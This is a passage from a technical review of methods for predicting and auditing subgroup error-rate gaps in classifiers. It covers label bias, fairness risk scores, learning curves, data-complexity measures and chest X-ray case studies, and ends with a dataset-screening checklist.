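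Even random label errors can distort an audit. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, randomly flipped labels in test data without changing the model. Measured performance, especially calibration, changed more for the smallest subgroup than for the largest. On one income task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%.

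The labels in real test sets may also be biased. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that two large public collections use diagnoses that rule-based software extracted from radiology reports. The labels for Ceccon and colleagues' chest X-rays were also extracted from reports by software, so their "unbiased" test set is only one to which they added no further bias. The COMPAS labels record only arrests, a weakness that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) also stress in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*.

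Some methods search for wrong labels without a correct set to compare them with. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, 2026) estimated how much each training case affects a model's predictions. When 20% of one class's labels were flipped in a set of handwritten digit images, this method found nearly 90% of the errors. The result for chest X-rays was weaker, though mislabelled cases did have consistently higher influence. The face study instead searched for places where a model's confident predictions differed from the outlines. When half of the women's outlines were too small, the rate of suspected errors was 15% for women and about 3% for men. When all of the women's outlines were too small, the signal weakened because the model had learned the mistake.

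Asking several experts to label the same cases helps only if they make different mistakes. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, eight radiologists read the X-rays of 500 patients and disagreed about equally often for every subgroup. The paper concludes that noisy labels are probably not a major cause of the gaps it found between subgroups. But disagreement rates don't reveal mistakes that all the radiologists share, such as overlooking the same signs in the same patients.

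## Subgroups with different outcome patterns or harder cases

Label bias is one reason people with the same features can have different recorded outcomes in two subgroups, but the difference can also be real. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) lists other possible causes: a feature may affect the outcome differently in each subgroup, the definition of the outcome may vary, or the dataset may lack a feature that helps predict the outcome. Whatever the cause, a classifier that isn't given subgroup membership will be wrong about such people more often in one subgroup than in the other.

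### The error gap at one set of features

Vasquez, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2022), in *Ex-Ante Assessment of Discrimination in Dataset*, proposed measuring this difference before training. For a person with features x, their "fairness risk score" is

r(x) = |P(Y=1|x, subgroup) − P(Y=1|x, others)|

Suppose that among people with the same features x, 40% of subgroup A and 70% of subgroup B have a positive outcome, so r(x) is 0.30. A classifier that sees only the features must flag all of these people or none of them. If it flags them, it misclassifies 60% of A and 30% of B. If it doesn't, it misclassifies 40% of A and 70% of B. The gap is 30 points either way, so r(x) equals the size of the misclassification gap at x for every classifier of this kind. But r(x) doesn't show which subgroup has more errors, because that depends on whether the classifier flags them.

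The subgroups' FPRs never differ at a single x, because the classifier flags either everyone with those features or no one, whichever subgroup they belong to. The overall FPR gap comes from differences in how the subgroups' true negatives are distributed over the features, so it can be large even when r is zero for everyone, as in the covariate-shift version of the appointment clinic.

The result also depends on subgroup membership not being an input to the classifier. If it were, the best choice in the example would be to flag B and not A, with error rates of 30% and 40%, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to 10. Pfohl and colleagues show that when a model is optimal for each subgroup, the distribution of its risk scores explains any remaining difference in performance.

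### From one set of features to everyone

The overall error gap also depends on how common each set of features is. Let e_A and e_B be a classifier's error rates at x in the two subgroups, and let P_A and P_B be the shares of each subgroup with those features. Then

error gap = |Σ e_A P_A − Σ e_B P_B|

= |Σ ½(e_A + e_B)(P_A − P_B) + Σ ½(e_A − e_B)(P_A + P_B)|

In the first sum, ½(e_A + e_B) is between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the subgroups' features. In the second, the size of e_A − e_B is r(x). Therefore

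error gap ≤ average r + TV

where "average r" is the mean of r's averages in the two subgroups. Vasquez and colleagues state this bound, but their printed proof drops the term for people whom the classifier doesn't flag. Without it, the number that multiplies P_A − P_B ranges from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, and the argument gives only average r plus twice TV. Restoring the term gives the bound as they state it. It resembles the first theorem of Ben-David and colleagues, but it counts total variation once.

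In the original clinic, r is 0.09 for patients who had missed an appointment before and 0.07 for the rest, with an average of 0.07. Total variation is 0.22, so the bound is 29 points. The actual gap is 6 points, with error rates of 14% for older patients and 20% for younger ones.

A small average r is therefore reassuring only when the subgroups' features are also similar. A large average doesn't guarantee an error gap either, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. However, Vasquez and colleagues prove a minimum error gap for a region of the features where both subgroups have the same distribution and one subgroup has more positives throughout. If a classifier flags everyone in that region, the error gap there equals the average r.

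### Estimating r with decision trees

Few people in a real dataset share exactly the same features, so estimating r requires a model. Vasquez and colleagues use an ensemble of decision trees called FORESEE. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort people into sets called leaves and makes the same prediction for everyone in a leaf. FORESEE trains each tree on a random subset of the people and features, and discards trees that predict badly. It then computes the difference between the two subgroups' error rates in each leaf. A person's score is the average of these differences over all the leaves the person falls into.

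One test of FORESEE used 5,000 simulated people whose features had the same distribution in both subgroups. Everyone in one subgroup had a positive outcome, while in the other the chance of one fell from 100% to zero as the features rose. Over 20 runs, FORESEE's average estimate matched the true r at almost every level. A more common approach, which estimates each subgroup's outcome relationship and subtracts one from the other, overestimated r when it was small and underestimated it when it was large.

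Real data are less favourable because each tree uses only some of the features, so a tree that lacks data on prior offences may attribute to race a difference that prior offences explain. FORESEE also averages absolute values, so chance differences inflate the score. In a leaf with 50 people from each subgroup and a true error rate of 20% in both, the measured absolute difference will average about 6 percentage points.

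Leaves that contain only one subgroup are a bigger problem. They occur because the trees can split on subgroup membership itself or on features that reveal it. FORESEE assigns the missing subgroup the highest error rate, so the score is high whatever the true r is. In data such as the Adult census records, where a helper model can predict sex with an AUC of 0.93, the score may partly measure how separable the subgroups are.

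### High-risk and low-risk people in three datasets

Vasquez and colleagues applied FORESEE to three datasets, grouping people by sex in Adult, by whether the defendant is African American in COMPAS, and by gender in Dropout, which records whether 4,706 students at a Latin American university left within two years. They trained four types of classifier, then compared the gaps among people with high and low scores. After looking at the scores, they set the cut-off at 0.5 for Adult and COMPAS but at 0.06 for Dropout.

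The table gives the gaps in percentage points, first for high-risk people and then for low-risk people. The paper does not report the FPR gaps. Its "inequality of odds" measure is consistent with the usual average of the true positive rate (TPR) gap and the FPR gap. If it is that average, the FPR gap is twice the measure minus the TPR gap.

| Dataset | Classifier | TPR gap | Selection-rate gap | Implied FPR gap |
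|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 50, 0 | 39, 7 | 26, 6 |
| | Random forest | 25, 3 | 37, 4 | 25, 3 |
| | Nearest neighbours | 23, 5 | 23, 1 | 10, 1 |
| | Support vector machine | 25, 1 | 43, 4 | 33, 3 |
| Dropout | Logistic regression | 50, 10 | 15, 6 | 0, 2 |
| | Random forest | 34, 17 | 5, 6 | 7, 2 |
| | Nearest neighbours | 23, 4 | 8, 4 | 4, 2 |
| | Support vector machine | 15, 10 | 3, 5 | 11, 2 |
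| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 29, 16 | 22, 21 | 10, 22 |
| | Random forest | 31, 8 | 22, 17 | 10, 25 |
| | Nearest neighbours | 32, 6 | 22, 15 | 9, 23 |
| | Support vector machine | 29, 9 | 21, 17 | 10, 23 |

In Adult, every gap is much larger among high-risk people. In Dropout, the TPR gaps are also larger, but the selection-rate gaps are slightly smaller with two of the classifiers. In COMPAS, the selection-rate gaps hardly differ between the two sets of people. Vasquez and colleagues explain that nearly every defendant had a score above 0.4, which they say confirms that COMPAS is a poor basis for automated decisions.

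Scores that high are hard to reconcile with base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Differences of 40 points at every set of features could produce this 12-point overall gap only if they ran in opposite directions or were offset by differences in the subgroups' features. The scores more likely result from how FORESEE treats leaves with only one subgroup.

If the implied figures are right, the score predicts the reverse of the actual pattern for false positives in COMPAS. With all four classifiers, the FPR gap is more than twice as large among the people the score rates as low-risk. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern total error. The paper doesn't report gaps in total error, so its experiments don't directly test the theorems.

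The clear result in Adult may also have a simpler explanation. High-risk people tended to be older, work longer hours and be married or divorced, and such people are the most likely to earn over $50,000. Hardly any young people who work few hours earn that much, so a classifier will predict a high income for almost nobody of either sex, and the gaps will be small. An ordinary estimate of each person's chance of a high income might have separated the two sets as well, but Vasquez and colleagues don't make that comparison.

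One suggestion is to leave high-risk cases to human decision-makers. Removing these cases from both the training and test data in the Adult dataset reduced the random forest's gap in true positive rate from 20 points to 2. Removing them only from the test data reduced it to 3, so most of the improvement came from not counting the difficult cases. The gap could reappear when people decide those cases.

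Newer methods may estimate such differences more reliably. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) derives confidence intervals for several measures of fairness in the data, including conditional mutual information, which can measure how much group membership helps predict the outcome once the features are known. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) searches for sets of people among whom two populations have unusually different outcomes. In simulations where the affected set was 30% of the data, its method outperformed the alternatives, including when the two populations' features also differed. The simulations used continuous outcomes and tested how well the method found the affected people, not whether a classifier made more errors about them.

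### When one subgroup is harder to predict

Even if r is zero everywhere, one subgroup can have more errors because more of its members have uncertain outcomes. Chen and colleagues split error into noise, bias and variance for people in the same subgroup with the same features. Noise is the error rate of the best possible prediction. Bias is 1 if the most common prediction among models trained on different samples differs from the best possible one, and 0 if it matches. Variance is the share of models whose prediction differs from the most common one.

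Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of missing an appointment. The best prediction is that the patient will turn up, so noise is 30%. If 80% of the trained models predict this, bias is 0 and variance is 20%. The expected error is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38

Noise and variance don't simply add up to 50%, because a model that disagrees with the best prediction is sometimes right by luck. Chen and colleagues correct for this by scaling the noise, here to 18 points. With such corrections, the gap between two subgroups becomes

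error gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

In this scheme, the best prediction can use subgroup membership. If the relationship between features and outcome differs so much between subgroups that the best predictions also differ, a classifier without access to membership will be biased for at least one subgroup. This is why the classifier in the earlier dataset with reversed outcomes misclassified 90% of the smaller subgroup.

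The split also works for the false positive rate (FPR) if one averages only over cases whose true label is negative. Noise is then the FPR of the best possible classifier, so the clinic's ten-point FPR gap is all noise. This noise can differ between groups simply because their base rates differ.

Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between subgroups, a model can equalise their error rates only by using new features or adding bias or variance. In practice, equalising without new features often means making worse predictions for some people. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish unfairness inherent in the data distribution from unfairness due to choices in developing the model. They found that existing fairness methods effectively remove the second kind on standard tabular datasets, but have more room for improvement when data has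 missing values.

Unequal predictability seems to be common. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) predicts the incomes of full-time workers in each US state from a single feature, such as age or education, and compares how much the feature can reduce the prediction error for men and women, or for white and non-white workers. The two reductions were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of 400 comparisons, and they differed by more than a factor of two in 26%. In North Dakota, knowing a worker's age reduced the error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. These are absolute reductions, so they also depend on how much incomes vary within each group. Models with many features might show smaller differences.

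### Would more data help?

Learning curves can help to separate variance from the other two components. An analyst trains models on samples of increasing size n and fits a curve to each subgroup's error:

error(n) = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the sample grows. The constant δ remains, and it combines noise with any lasting bias.

Suppose the error rates of two subgroups follow 2/√n + 0.10 and 4/√n + 0.10. With 1,600 training cases from each, the error rates are 15% and 20%. With 10,000, they are 12% and 14%, and the gap approaches zero as n grows. If the second curve levels off at 0.16 instead, the gap falls from 11 points to 8 but never goes below 6, so closing it would require better features or a different type of model. The curves can also cross, so a gap that is zero at one sample size may reopen at a larger one. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) points out that these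 forecasts assume the new data come from the same distribution as the old.

Chen and colleagues fitted learning curves on the Adult dataset, using a random forest that didn't use sex as an input. The false positive rate (FPR) was 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, while the false negative rate (FNR) was 38.8% for men and 44.8% for women. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the FNR gap by 40%. Extrapolating the curves to unlimited data gives an FNR gap of about 4 points and an FPR gap of about 8 points. The FPR gap was already 7.8 points, so more data of the same kind probably wouldn't reduce it.

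The features also seemed to work less well for some women than for men in similar jobs. Among people in executive or managerial occupations, the FNR was 41% for women and 16% for men. In other occupations, it was 54% for women and 46% for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories might help.

In a second test, a classifier predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from clinical notes. Error was highest for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" and lowest for Hispanic patients. These groups also had the highest and lowest death rates (18.4% and 10.3%). But death rates didn't fully explain the differences in error, since Black patients had a similar death rate to Hispanic patients (10.9%) and a very different error rate. False positive rates differed less clearly between groups, with many overlapping confidence intervals.

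Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and more training data did not reliably reduce them. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend adding features such as laboratory results for these patients. Some groups are small, with only 583 Asian patients in the whole dataset, so chance may explain part of the range.

Chen and colleagues' third dataset suggested that more data could help. It contained 13,244 book reviews, 18% of them about books by women, and the task was to predict the rating from the text. The mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Adding reviews of books by women sharply reduced the error for those books. The curves fitted to error against sample size levelled off at almost the same value for both groups, which Chen and colleagues interpret as equal noise. But that value was about 0.001, which would mean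 that a review's text predicts its rating almost perfectly, and that is hard to believe. The curves are more convincing as descriptions of error at the sample sizes they cover than as estimates of noise.

Other methods of estimating noise also disagree. For men in Adult, a nearest-neighbour method gave an estimate of 10% to 19%, while another method gave at most 4%. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains that researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly because they don't know the best possible classifier. They can still test whether a more flexible model narrows the gap. In *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024), more flexible models generally reduced gaps in AUC, true positive rate or true negative rate on three datasets about law school, income and crime, but made no significant difference in a couple of cases.

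### Measuring difficulty without the final classifier

Complexity measures use the dataset itself to estimate how hard a classification problem is. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) surveys more than twenty such measures. The difficulty may come from classes that the features cannot distinguish, from too few cases, or from a complicated boundary between the classes. An analyst can compute the same measure for each subgroup and compare the results.

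One measure, called C2, describes only the balance of outcomes. With two outcomes and a base rate of p,

C2 = 1 − 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)

C2 is 0 when the outcomes are equally common and approaches 1 when one is very rare. In the clinic, it is 0.53 for older patients and 0.08 for younger ones. Two groups with different C2 values must therefore have different base rates, but different base rates can produce the same C2. For example, base rates of 20% and 80% both give 0.53.

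N1 measures how many cases lie near the boundary between outcomes. To calculate it, we link all the cases into a tree with the shortest total length, then find the share of cases linked directly to a case with the other outcome. Suppose eight patients are evenly spaced along one feature, and their outcomes are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Only the middle two are linked to a patient with the other outcome, so N1 is 0.25. If the outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, six patients are, so N1 is 0.75.

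N1 also depends on the base rate. If many patients are ordered by a single feature that is unrelated to their outcomes, N1 will be about 0.75 when half are positive but only 0.27 when a tenth are. Wrong labels also raise N1, because a mislabelled case often sits among cases with the other outcome.

L3 measures how badly a straight boundary fits. It is the error rate of a trained linear classifier on artificial cases, each placed between two real cases with the same outcome. If illness is common at both very low and very high blood pressure, while healthy people are in the middle, many artificial "ill" cases will fall among the healthy and L3 will be high.

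### Do differences in complexity predict gaps?

Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *Uncovering Fairness through Data Complexity as an Early Indicator*, generated 73 synthetic datasets with various biases, such as wrong labels or missing members of one subgroup, and trained logistic regressions, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on each. They then looked for association rules of the form "if a complexity measure differs by more than 0.1 between subgroups, a fairness gap will exceed 10 percentage points". The fairness gaps were differences in selection rates, TPRs and how often a positive prediction is correct, but not in FPRs.

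The search produced 24 rules, which were also checked on 30 real cases. In the table, support is the share of all datasets that have both the complexity difference and the gap. Confidence is the share of datasets with the complexity difference that also have the gap. A rule is informative only if its confidence is well above the share of all datasets that have the gap, shown as "overall".

| Measure | Gap | Synthetic: support | Confidence | Overall | Real: support | Confidence | Overall |
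|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | Selection rate, decision tree | 44% | 97% | 56% | 40% | 67% | 47% |
| C2 | TPR, logistic regression | 25% | 55% | 38% | 40% | 67% | 50% |
| C2 | TPR, nearest neighbours | 12% | 27% | 26% | 33% | 56% | 40% |
| N1 | TPR, logistic regression | 14% | 91% | 38% | 20% | 67% | 50% |
| N1 | TPR, nearest neighbours | 14% | 91% | 26% | 17% | 56% | 40% |
| L3 | TPR, logistic regression | 11% | 80% | 38% | 27% | 67% | 50% |

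The most reliable rules in the synthetic data link C2 to selection rates, which is unsurprising because a reasonably accurate classifier will select more people from the subgroup with more positives. C2 was much less useful for predicting gaps in TPR, and it provided almost no information about them with nearest neighbours.

N1 and L3 did better on true positive rate (TPR), but their rules are each based on only 10 or 11 synthetic datasets. Many of the 73 datasets are versions of the same few scenarios with different amounts of bias, so they provide less evidence than 73 independent datasets would.

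All 24 rules still held in the right direction on the real data, though many became weaker. N1 differed by more than 0.1 in nine of the 30 real cases. Logistic regression had a large TPR gap in six of those nine and in nine of the other 21, and chance alone would produce a contrast at least this strong about one time in five. The evidence for C2 is somewhat better, with large TPR gaps in 12 of the 18 cases with the complexity difference and 3 of the 12 without it. But the 30 cases come from only 24 datasets, including one that compares red and white wine and another with just 70 people.

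Subgroups can also differ in measured complexity without large fairness gaps. When Suárez Ferreira and colleagues randomly removed members of one subgroup, several complexity measures diverged sharply, but almost all the fairness gaps stayed within 10 points. Some of these measures depend on how densely the cases are packed, so they can rate a smaller sample as more complex even when it is no harder to classify. In the scenarios with a badly measured or missing feature, neither the complexity measures nor the fairness gaps changed much.

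Suárez Ferreira and colleagues conclude that complexity differences can serve as early warnings. For C2, an analyst could get the same information by subtracting base rates, which would also show which subgroup has more positives. The fixed cut-off of 0.1 also corresponds to different gaps in base rate. A change from 20% to 24% is enough to cross it, but a rate of 50% must fall to about 38%. N1 and L3 could add information, but the study doesn't test whether they improve predictions once the base rates are known.

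### What the methods require

Unlike a plain distance between the subgroups' features, these approaches all need recorded outcomes.

| Approach | Outcomes needed? | Models needed | Requirement for subgroup data | Gap addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | No | None, or a helper model | Enough people to estimate the distance | Selection rate, as an upper bound if the distance is total variation |
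| Fairness risk score r | Yes | Many decision trees | Members of both subgroups with similar features | Total error |
| Learning curves | Yes | Many, at several sample sizes | Enough test cases for each error rate | Any error rate, including FPR |
| Complexity differences | Yes | None, or simple ones | Similar sizes, with both outcomes present | Selection rate, TPR and precision in the tests |

Learning curves come closest to forecasting an FPR gap, but producing them requires training models of the intended type, so they help little if the aim is to avoid training. They are more useful for deciding what data to collect next.

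The main difficulty in estimating r is finding enough comparable people. If about half of the outcomes are positive, estimating r to within 10 points at 95% confidence takes about 190 people from each subgroup for every combination of feature values. The clinic's 500 younger patients would be enough for one yes-or-no feature but not for two. With more features, estimating r requires a model based on the assumption that people with similar features have similar outcomes.

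## Testing a predictor and using it before training

The census discrepancy, the balance indexes and the complexity measures were each associated with larger error gaps in some data, but none of the studies checked whether adding the measure to the difference in base rates improved prediction of those gaps. A better test would not be hard to design, though finding enough datasets for it would take work.

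### What a fair test needs

Testing a predictor requires many datasets, because pairs of subgroups from one dataset are not independent. Five subgroups make ten pairs, and a subgroup with an unusual FPR appears in four of them. This is how a single group of areas produced most of the correlation in the second census test. A researcher needs about 30 independent datasets, by a standard power calculation, for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between a discrepancy and the FPR gap. If the correlation beyond what base rates explain is only 0.3, the researcher needs about 85.

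The predictor should also have to beat a simple baseline. For each dataset in turn, the researcher can fit

FPR gap = a + b × base-rate difference + c × discrepancy

to all the other datasets and use the result to predict the gap in the one left out. All three quantities are absolute sizes here, because a discrepancy has no sign. The researcher then repeats this with c fixed at zero. If the predictions are no worse, the discrepancy is superfluous.

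The baseline should also include subgroup size, because small samples inflate the estimates of both the distance between two subgroups and the absolute gap in their error rates. Across datasets of different sizes, these estimates will therefore tend to be correlated even if every true distance and gap is zero. Drawing the same number of people from every subgroup in every dataset avoids this.

Researchers often add bias to a dataset so that they know what is wrong with it. Such experiments can show that a mechanism causes gaps in error rates, but not how often it does so in ordinary data. In Ceccon and colleagues' data, for example, the helper model's AUC ranked the TPR gaps well only after the researchers flipped labels. A fair test includes unaltered datasets and reports their results separately.

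The researcher also has to fix the threshold before seeing any error rates. Oldfield and colleagues tried 99 thresholds on the Adult data and found that the differences in error rates fluctuated considerably, especially in the middle of the range. A researcher who chose the threshold afterwards could make almost any predictor look good. For the same reason, the researcher has to choose the distance, the number of latent classes and the type of classifier in advance.

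### Intervals for small subgroups

A measured FPR of zero can mean very little. Suppose a classifier makes no false positives among 24 true negatives, about the number of deprived areas from the top census band in one test split. If the true FPR is q, the chance of seeing no false positives is (1 − q)²⁴. The largest q that still gives this result at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − q)²⁴ = 0.05

so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 0.117. The result is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 12%, with one-sided 95% confidence. The more common two-sided interval goes up to 14%, which would include the 12.25% measured in the band with the fewest minority residents.

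A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of negatives, which here gives 12.5%. By the same rule, an analyst needs about 100 actual negatives, with no false positives among them, to rule out an FPR above 3%. Comparing two subgroups takes far more data: an analyst needs nearly 700 actual negatives from each to have an 80% chance of telling an FPR of 10% from one of 15%.

One remedy is to oversample small subgroups in the test set. *meval* (2025), which presents a statistical toolbox for comparing subgroups, does this with chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each of five race groups, it samples 35 positive cases of each of 11 labels, which gives 1,757 images. The model's average AUC was 0.84 on the validation data and 0.79 on this test set. A balanced test set makes small subgroups easier to compare, but its error rates differ from those a hospital would see.

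### Chest X-rays from two hospitals

A classifier's unequal error rates could come from what it learned from its training data or from which people it was tested on. A random split of one dataset can't separate these causes, because both halves have the same composition. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) separated them by training one neural network on CheXpert (127,118 images from Stanford) and another on MIMIC-CXR (183,207 images from Boston), then testing both networks on both collections.

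Glocker and colleagues looked mainly at two labels, "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) and "no finding" (the report mentions no disease). A false positive for "no finding" is therefore an ill patient whom the network classifies as healthy. An earlier study had found more of these errors among Black patients and described them as underdiagnosis bias. Glocker and colleagues set each network's threshold to give an overall FPR of 20%. The table lists the figure for white patients first, then the figure for Black patients.

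| Label and test data | Base rate | FPR, trained on the same collection | FPR, trained on the other collection | FPR, resampled test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 8%, 11% | 20%, 23% | 20%, 23% | 20%, 20% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 29%, 36% | 19%, 25% | 19%, 25% | 20%, 21% |
| Effusion, CheXpert | 41%, 33% | 21%, 16% | 20%, 17% | 21%, 18% |
| Effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 27%, 17% | 22%, 15% | 22%, 14% | 22%, 16% |

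Swapping the training data changed no gap by more than two points, although the datasets are quite different. Black patients make up 7% of the images in CheXpert and 19% in MIMIC-CXR, and "no finding" is more than three times as common in MIMIC-CXR. The gaps in TPR also stayed much the same. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the gaps may come from the composition of the test sets rather than bias in the models.

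The swap can only rule out causes that differ between the collections. More than three-quarters of the patients in each are white, and software extracted both sets of labels from radiologists' reports. If doctors in Boston and Stanford overlook the same signs in the same kinds of patients, both networks will learn the same mistake.

Glocker and colleagues then resampled the test sets so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and rates of disease. For "no finding", the FPR gap vanished in CheXpert and shrank from six points to one in MIMIC-CXR. Changing only the ratio of positives to negatives can't change an FPR at a fixed threshold, because the FPR is calculated only from negatives. The resampling probably worked by changing which negatives were in the test set. Black patients were on average several years younger than white patients, and younger patients were closer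 to healthy ones in the network's internal features. This is the kind of class-conditional difference that limits how large an FPR gap can be.

For effusion, most of the gap remained. In CheXpert, the network was also slightly worse at ranking Black patients (an AUC of 0.85 against 0.87 after resampling), so a different threshold would not fully solve the problem. Glocker and colleagues mention wrong labels, which resampling can't correct, as a possible cause.

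The table also provides a small test of base rates as a predictor. In all four rows, the group with the higher base rate has the higher FPR, and ranking the rows by signed base-rate difference gives the same order as ranking them by signed FPR gap. Four rows from two hospitals are not much evidence, particularly because the two labels are mutually exclusive.

Even if a helper model can predict the subgroup from a disease model's features, the disease model may not use that information. In the experiment, Glocker and colleagues froze the disease network and trained a new last layer to recognise race, which reached an AUC of about 0.78. A network trained only on everyday photographs did equally well, and even one with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75.

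Information about race may still affect a classifier's errors. When Glocker and colleagues trained a single network to predict disease, race and sex together, its AUC for disease hardly changed. But in MIMIC-CXR the FPR gap between Black and white patients grew from six points to nine for "no finding" and from seven to twelve for effusion. In CheXpert the gap changed by about one point.

Later studies have mostly adopted the resampling. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) rebalances its test set so that differences in disease rates are not mistaken for the model's behaviour. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* goes further by comparing groups within the same hospital, age band and X-ray view, across several networks. It finds that the differences arise at the shared decision threshold. This is consistent with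 Glocker and colleagues' results for "no finding", where AUCs were similar across groups but error rates shifted.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* attributes unequal error rates more to the training data. Its model did worse for younger and older patients, who were underrepresented, and worse for women than for men in every dataset. But the study did not vary the demographic make-up of the training data, so it can't rule out that those patients were harder to diagnose.

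To predict error gaps, an analyst should measure base rates and distances on people like those the classifier will be used on, even if the training data come from elsewhere. The errors in CheXpert depended largely on Stanford's patients, whom a discrepancy computed on the Boston training images would not have described.

### The missing theory

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that AI researchers describe models in detail after training but rarely predict anything about them beforehand. The main exception is scaling laws, which forecast a language model's average prediction error from its size and computing budget. In their view, fairness research is further behind than other fields. Researchers document biases in data and in models, but few studies connect the two quantitatively.

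One example is an image generator that should show women in each profession at the rate given in official labour statistics. Matching the share of women in the training images to that rate does not produce this result, and no known training method does. In research on classifiers, bias grew mainly when group membership was easier to recognise than the class. That suggests comparing the helper model's performance with the difficulty of the task, which an AUC for the subgroup alone does not measure.

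Their complaint is a little too sweeping for simple classifiers. Ravishankar and colleagues predicted fairly accurately how far a known sampling distortion would shift a model's scores, and Camp's theorem gives the direction of an FPR gap under conditions that an analyst can check. Pfohl and colleagues show that assumptions about how the data arose let one anticipate which performance measures should differ between subgroups. But these results all depend on information that a dataset doesn't contain, such as the size of the distortion or the causal order of features and outcome.

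Biderman and colleagues regard a curve fitted to past training runs as useful but not as an explanation, because nobody could say when it would stop working. They would therefore want more than a distance between subgroups that happened to forecast gaps in error rates well. A reliable curve would still be enough to start screening datasets.

### Screening a dataset in seven steps

Until a tested predictor exists, an analyst can combine several weaker checks. The table shows these checks in order for the clinic that predicts who will miss an appointment and compares older with younger patients.

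| Step | In the clinic (older, younger) | Can rule in | Can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup counts | 800 and 300 true negatives | Too little data to measure an FPR | Nothing about the gap |
| Base rates | 20% and 40% | A likely direction for the FPR gap | Nothing on their own |
| Class-conditional discrepancy | 0.10 among those who turned up | Nothing on its own | An FPR gap above 10 points |
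| Outcome relationship | 64% and 73% with a past missed appointment, 8% and 14% without | A shared score that is wrong for one subgroup | That cause of error, if the estimates are precise |
| Label checks | Reception records against a second source | Label bias | Only mistakes that the second source doesn't share |
| Pilot model | FPRs of 10% and 20% | A gap in a simple model | A large gap in similar models |
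| Audit of the final model | FPRs at the final threshold | A gap in the model people will use | A large gap in the subgroups and population tested |

**Counts and base rates** take minutes to check. The precision of a subgroup's FPR depends on how many people in it have a negative true label, not on its total size. If that number is 24, no later step will give a precise FPR, and the analyst should collect more data or say that the question is open. Equal base rates don't guarantee equal error rates, as Rodrigues and Recamonde-Mendoza found in balanced psychiatric data.

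When measured as total variation distance, the class-conditional discrepancy sets an upper limit on the FPR gap for any classifier that doesn't receive subgroup membership. A small value is more informative than a large one because it rules out a large gap. Estimates from raw shares tend to be too high, which leaves the limit valid, but a weak helper model underestimates the discrepancy and can make the limit too low.

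To check the outcome relationship, the analyst can fit one model to everybody and then compare the subgroups' actual outcomes among people with the same score. A clear difference, like the clinic's, is a reason to look for a missing feature, such as changing work shifts. The FPRs can still be unequal if there is no difference, as in the covariate-shift version of the clinic example.

**Label checks** need information from outside the dataset. The Data Bias Profile can suggest that labels are biased, but a real difference in base rates can produce the same pattern. Experts can check the labels directly by reviewing a random sample from each subgroup, though even 100 people per subgroup can be too few. Suppose 5% of a subgroup are recorded as ill, and experts recheck 100 people recorded as healthy and find no mistakes. Up to 3% of those recorded as healthy could still be ill, and more than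 a third of all illness in the subgroup would then be unrecorded.

How uncertain cases are labeled also matters. Like earlier work, the 2026 study of chest X-ray foundation models counts every case not marked positive as negative, including uncertain ones. If radiologists hedge more often about one subgroup, correct flags on its patients will count as false positives more often. An analyst who finds label bias has to correct it and start again from the first step, because even the counts of true negatives depend on the labels.

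The **pilot model** should be simple, such as a logistic regression, and use the intended features and threshold. When a subgroup is small, cross-validation measures the gap more precisely than a single held-out test set. If the clinic held out a fifth of its patients, the test set would contain about 60 younger patients who turned up, and the measured FPR gap of 10 points would have a margin of error of 11 points. Cross-validation rotates the held-out part so that every patient is scored by a model that did not train on them. This reduces the margin to about 5 points, which is slightly too low because the models share most of their training data.

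### Auditing subgroups that nobody named

The final audit repeats the measurement on the finished model, at the threshold people will use. It should also cover subgroups other than the demographic ones chosen at the start. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on X-rays. The condition's prevalence ranged from 10% to 24% across subgroups defined by patient records, such as demographic groups, but from 8% to 61% across subgroups that an algorithm found from the model's features and predictions. Since prevalence affects measured performance, an audit of only the usual subgroups can miss much of the variation.

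Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, describe AFISP, a program that finds the part of a test set where a model does worst and then looks for short descriptions of the patients in it. They applied it to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics. The model's overall AUC was 0.986. AFISP found 13 subgroups with a clearly lower AUC, and the lowest was 0.81, for 562 patients with both anaemia and lung disease.

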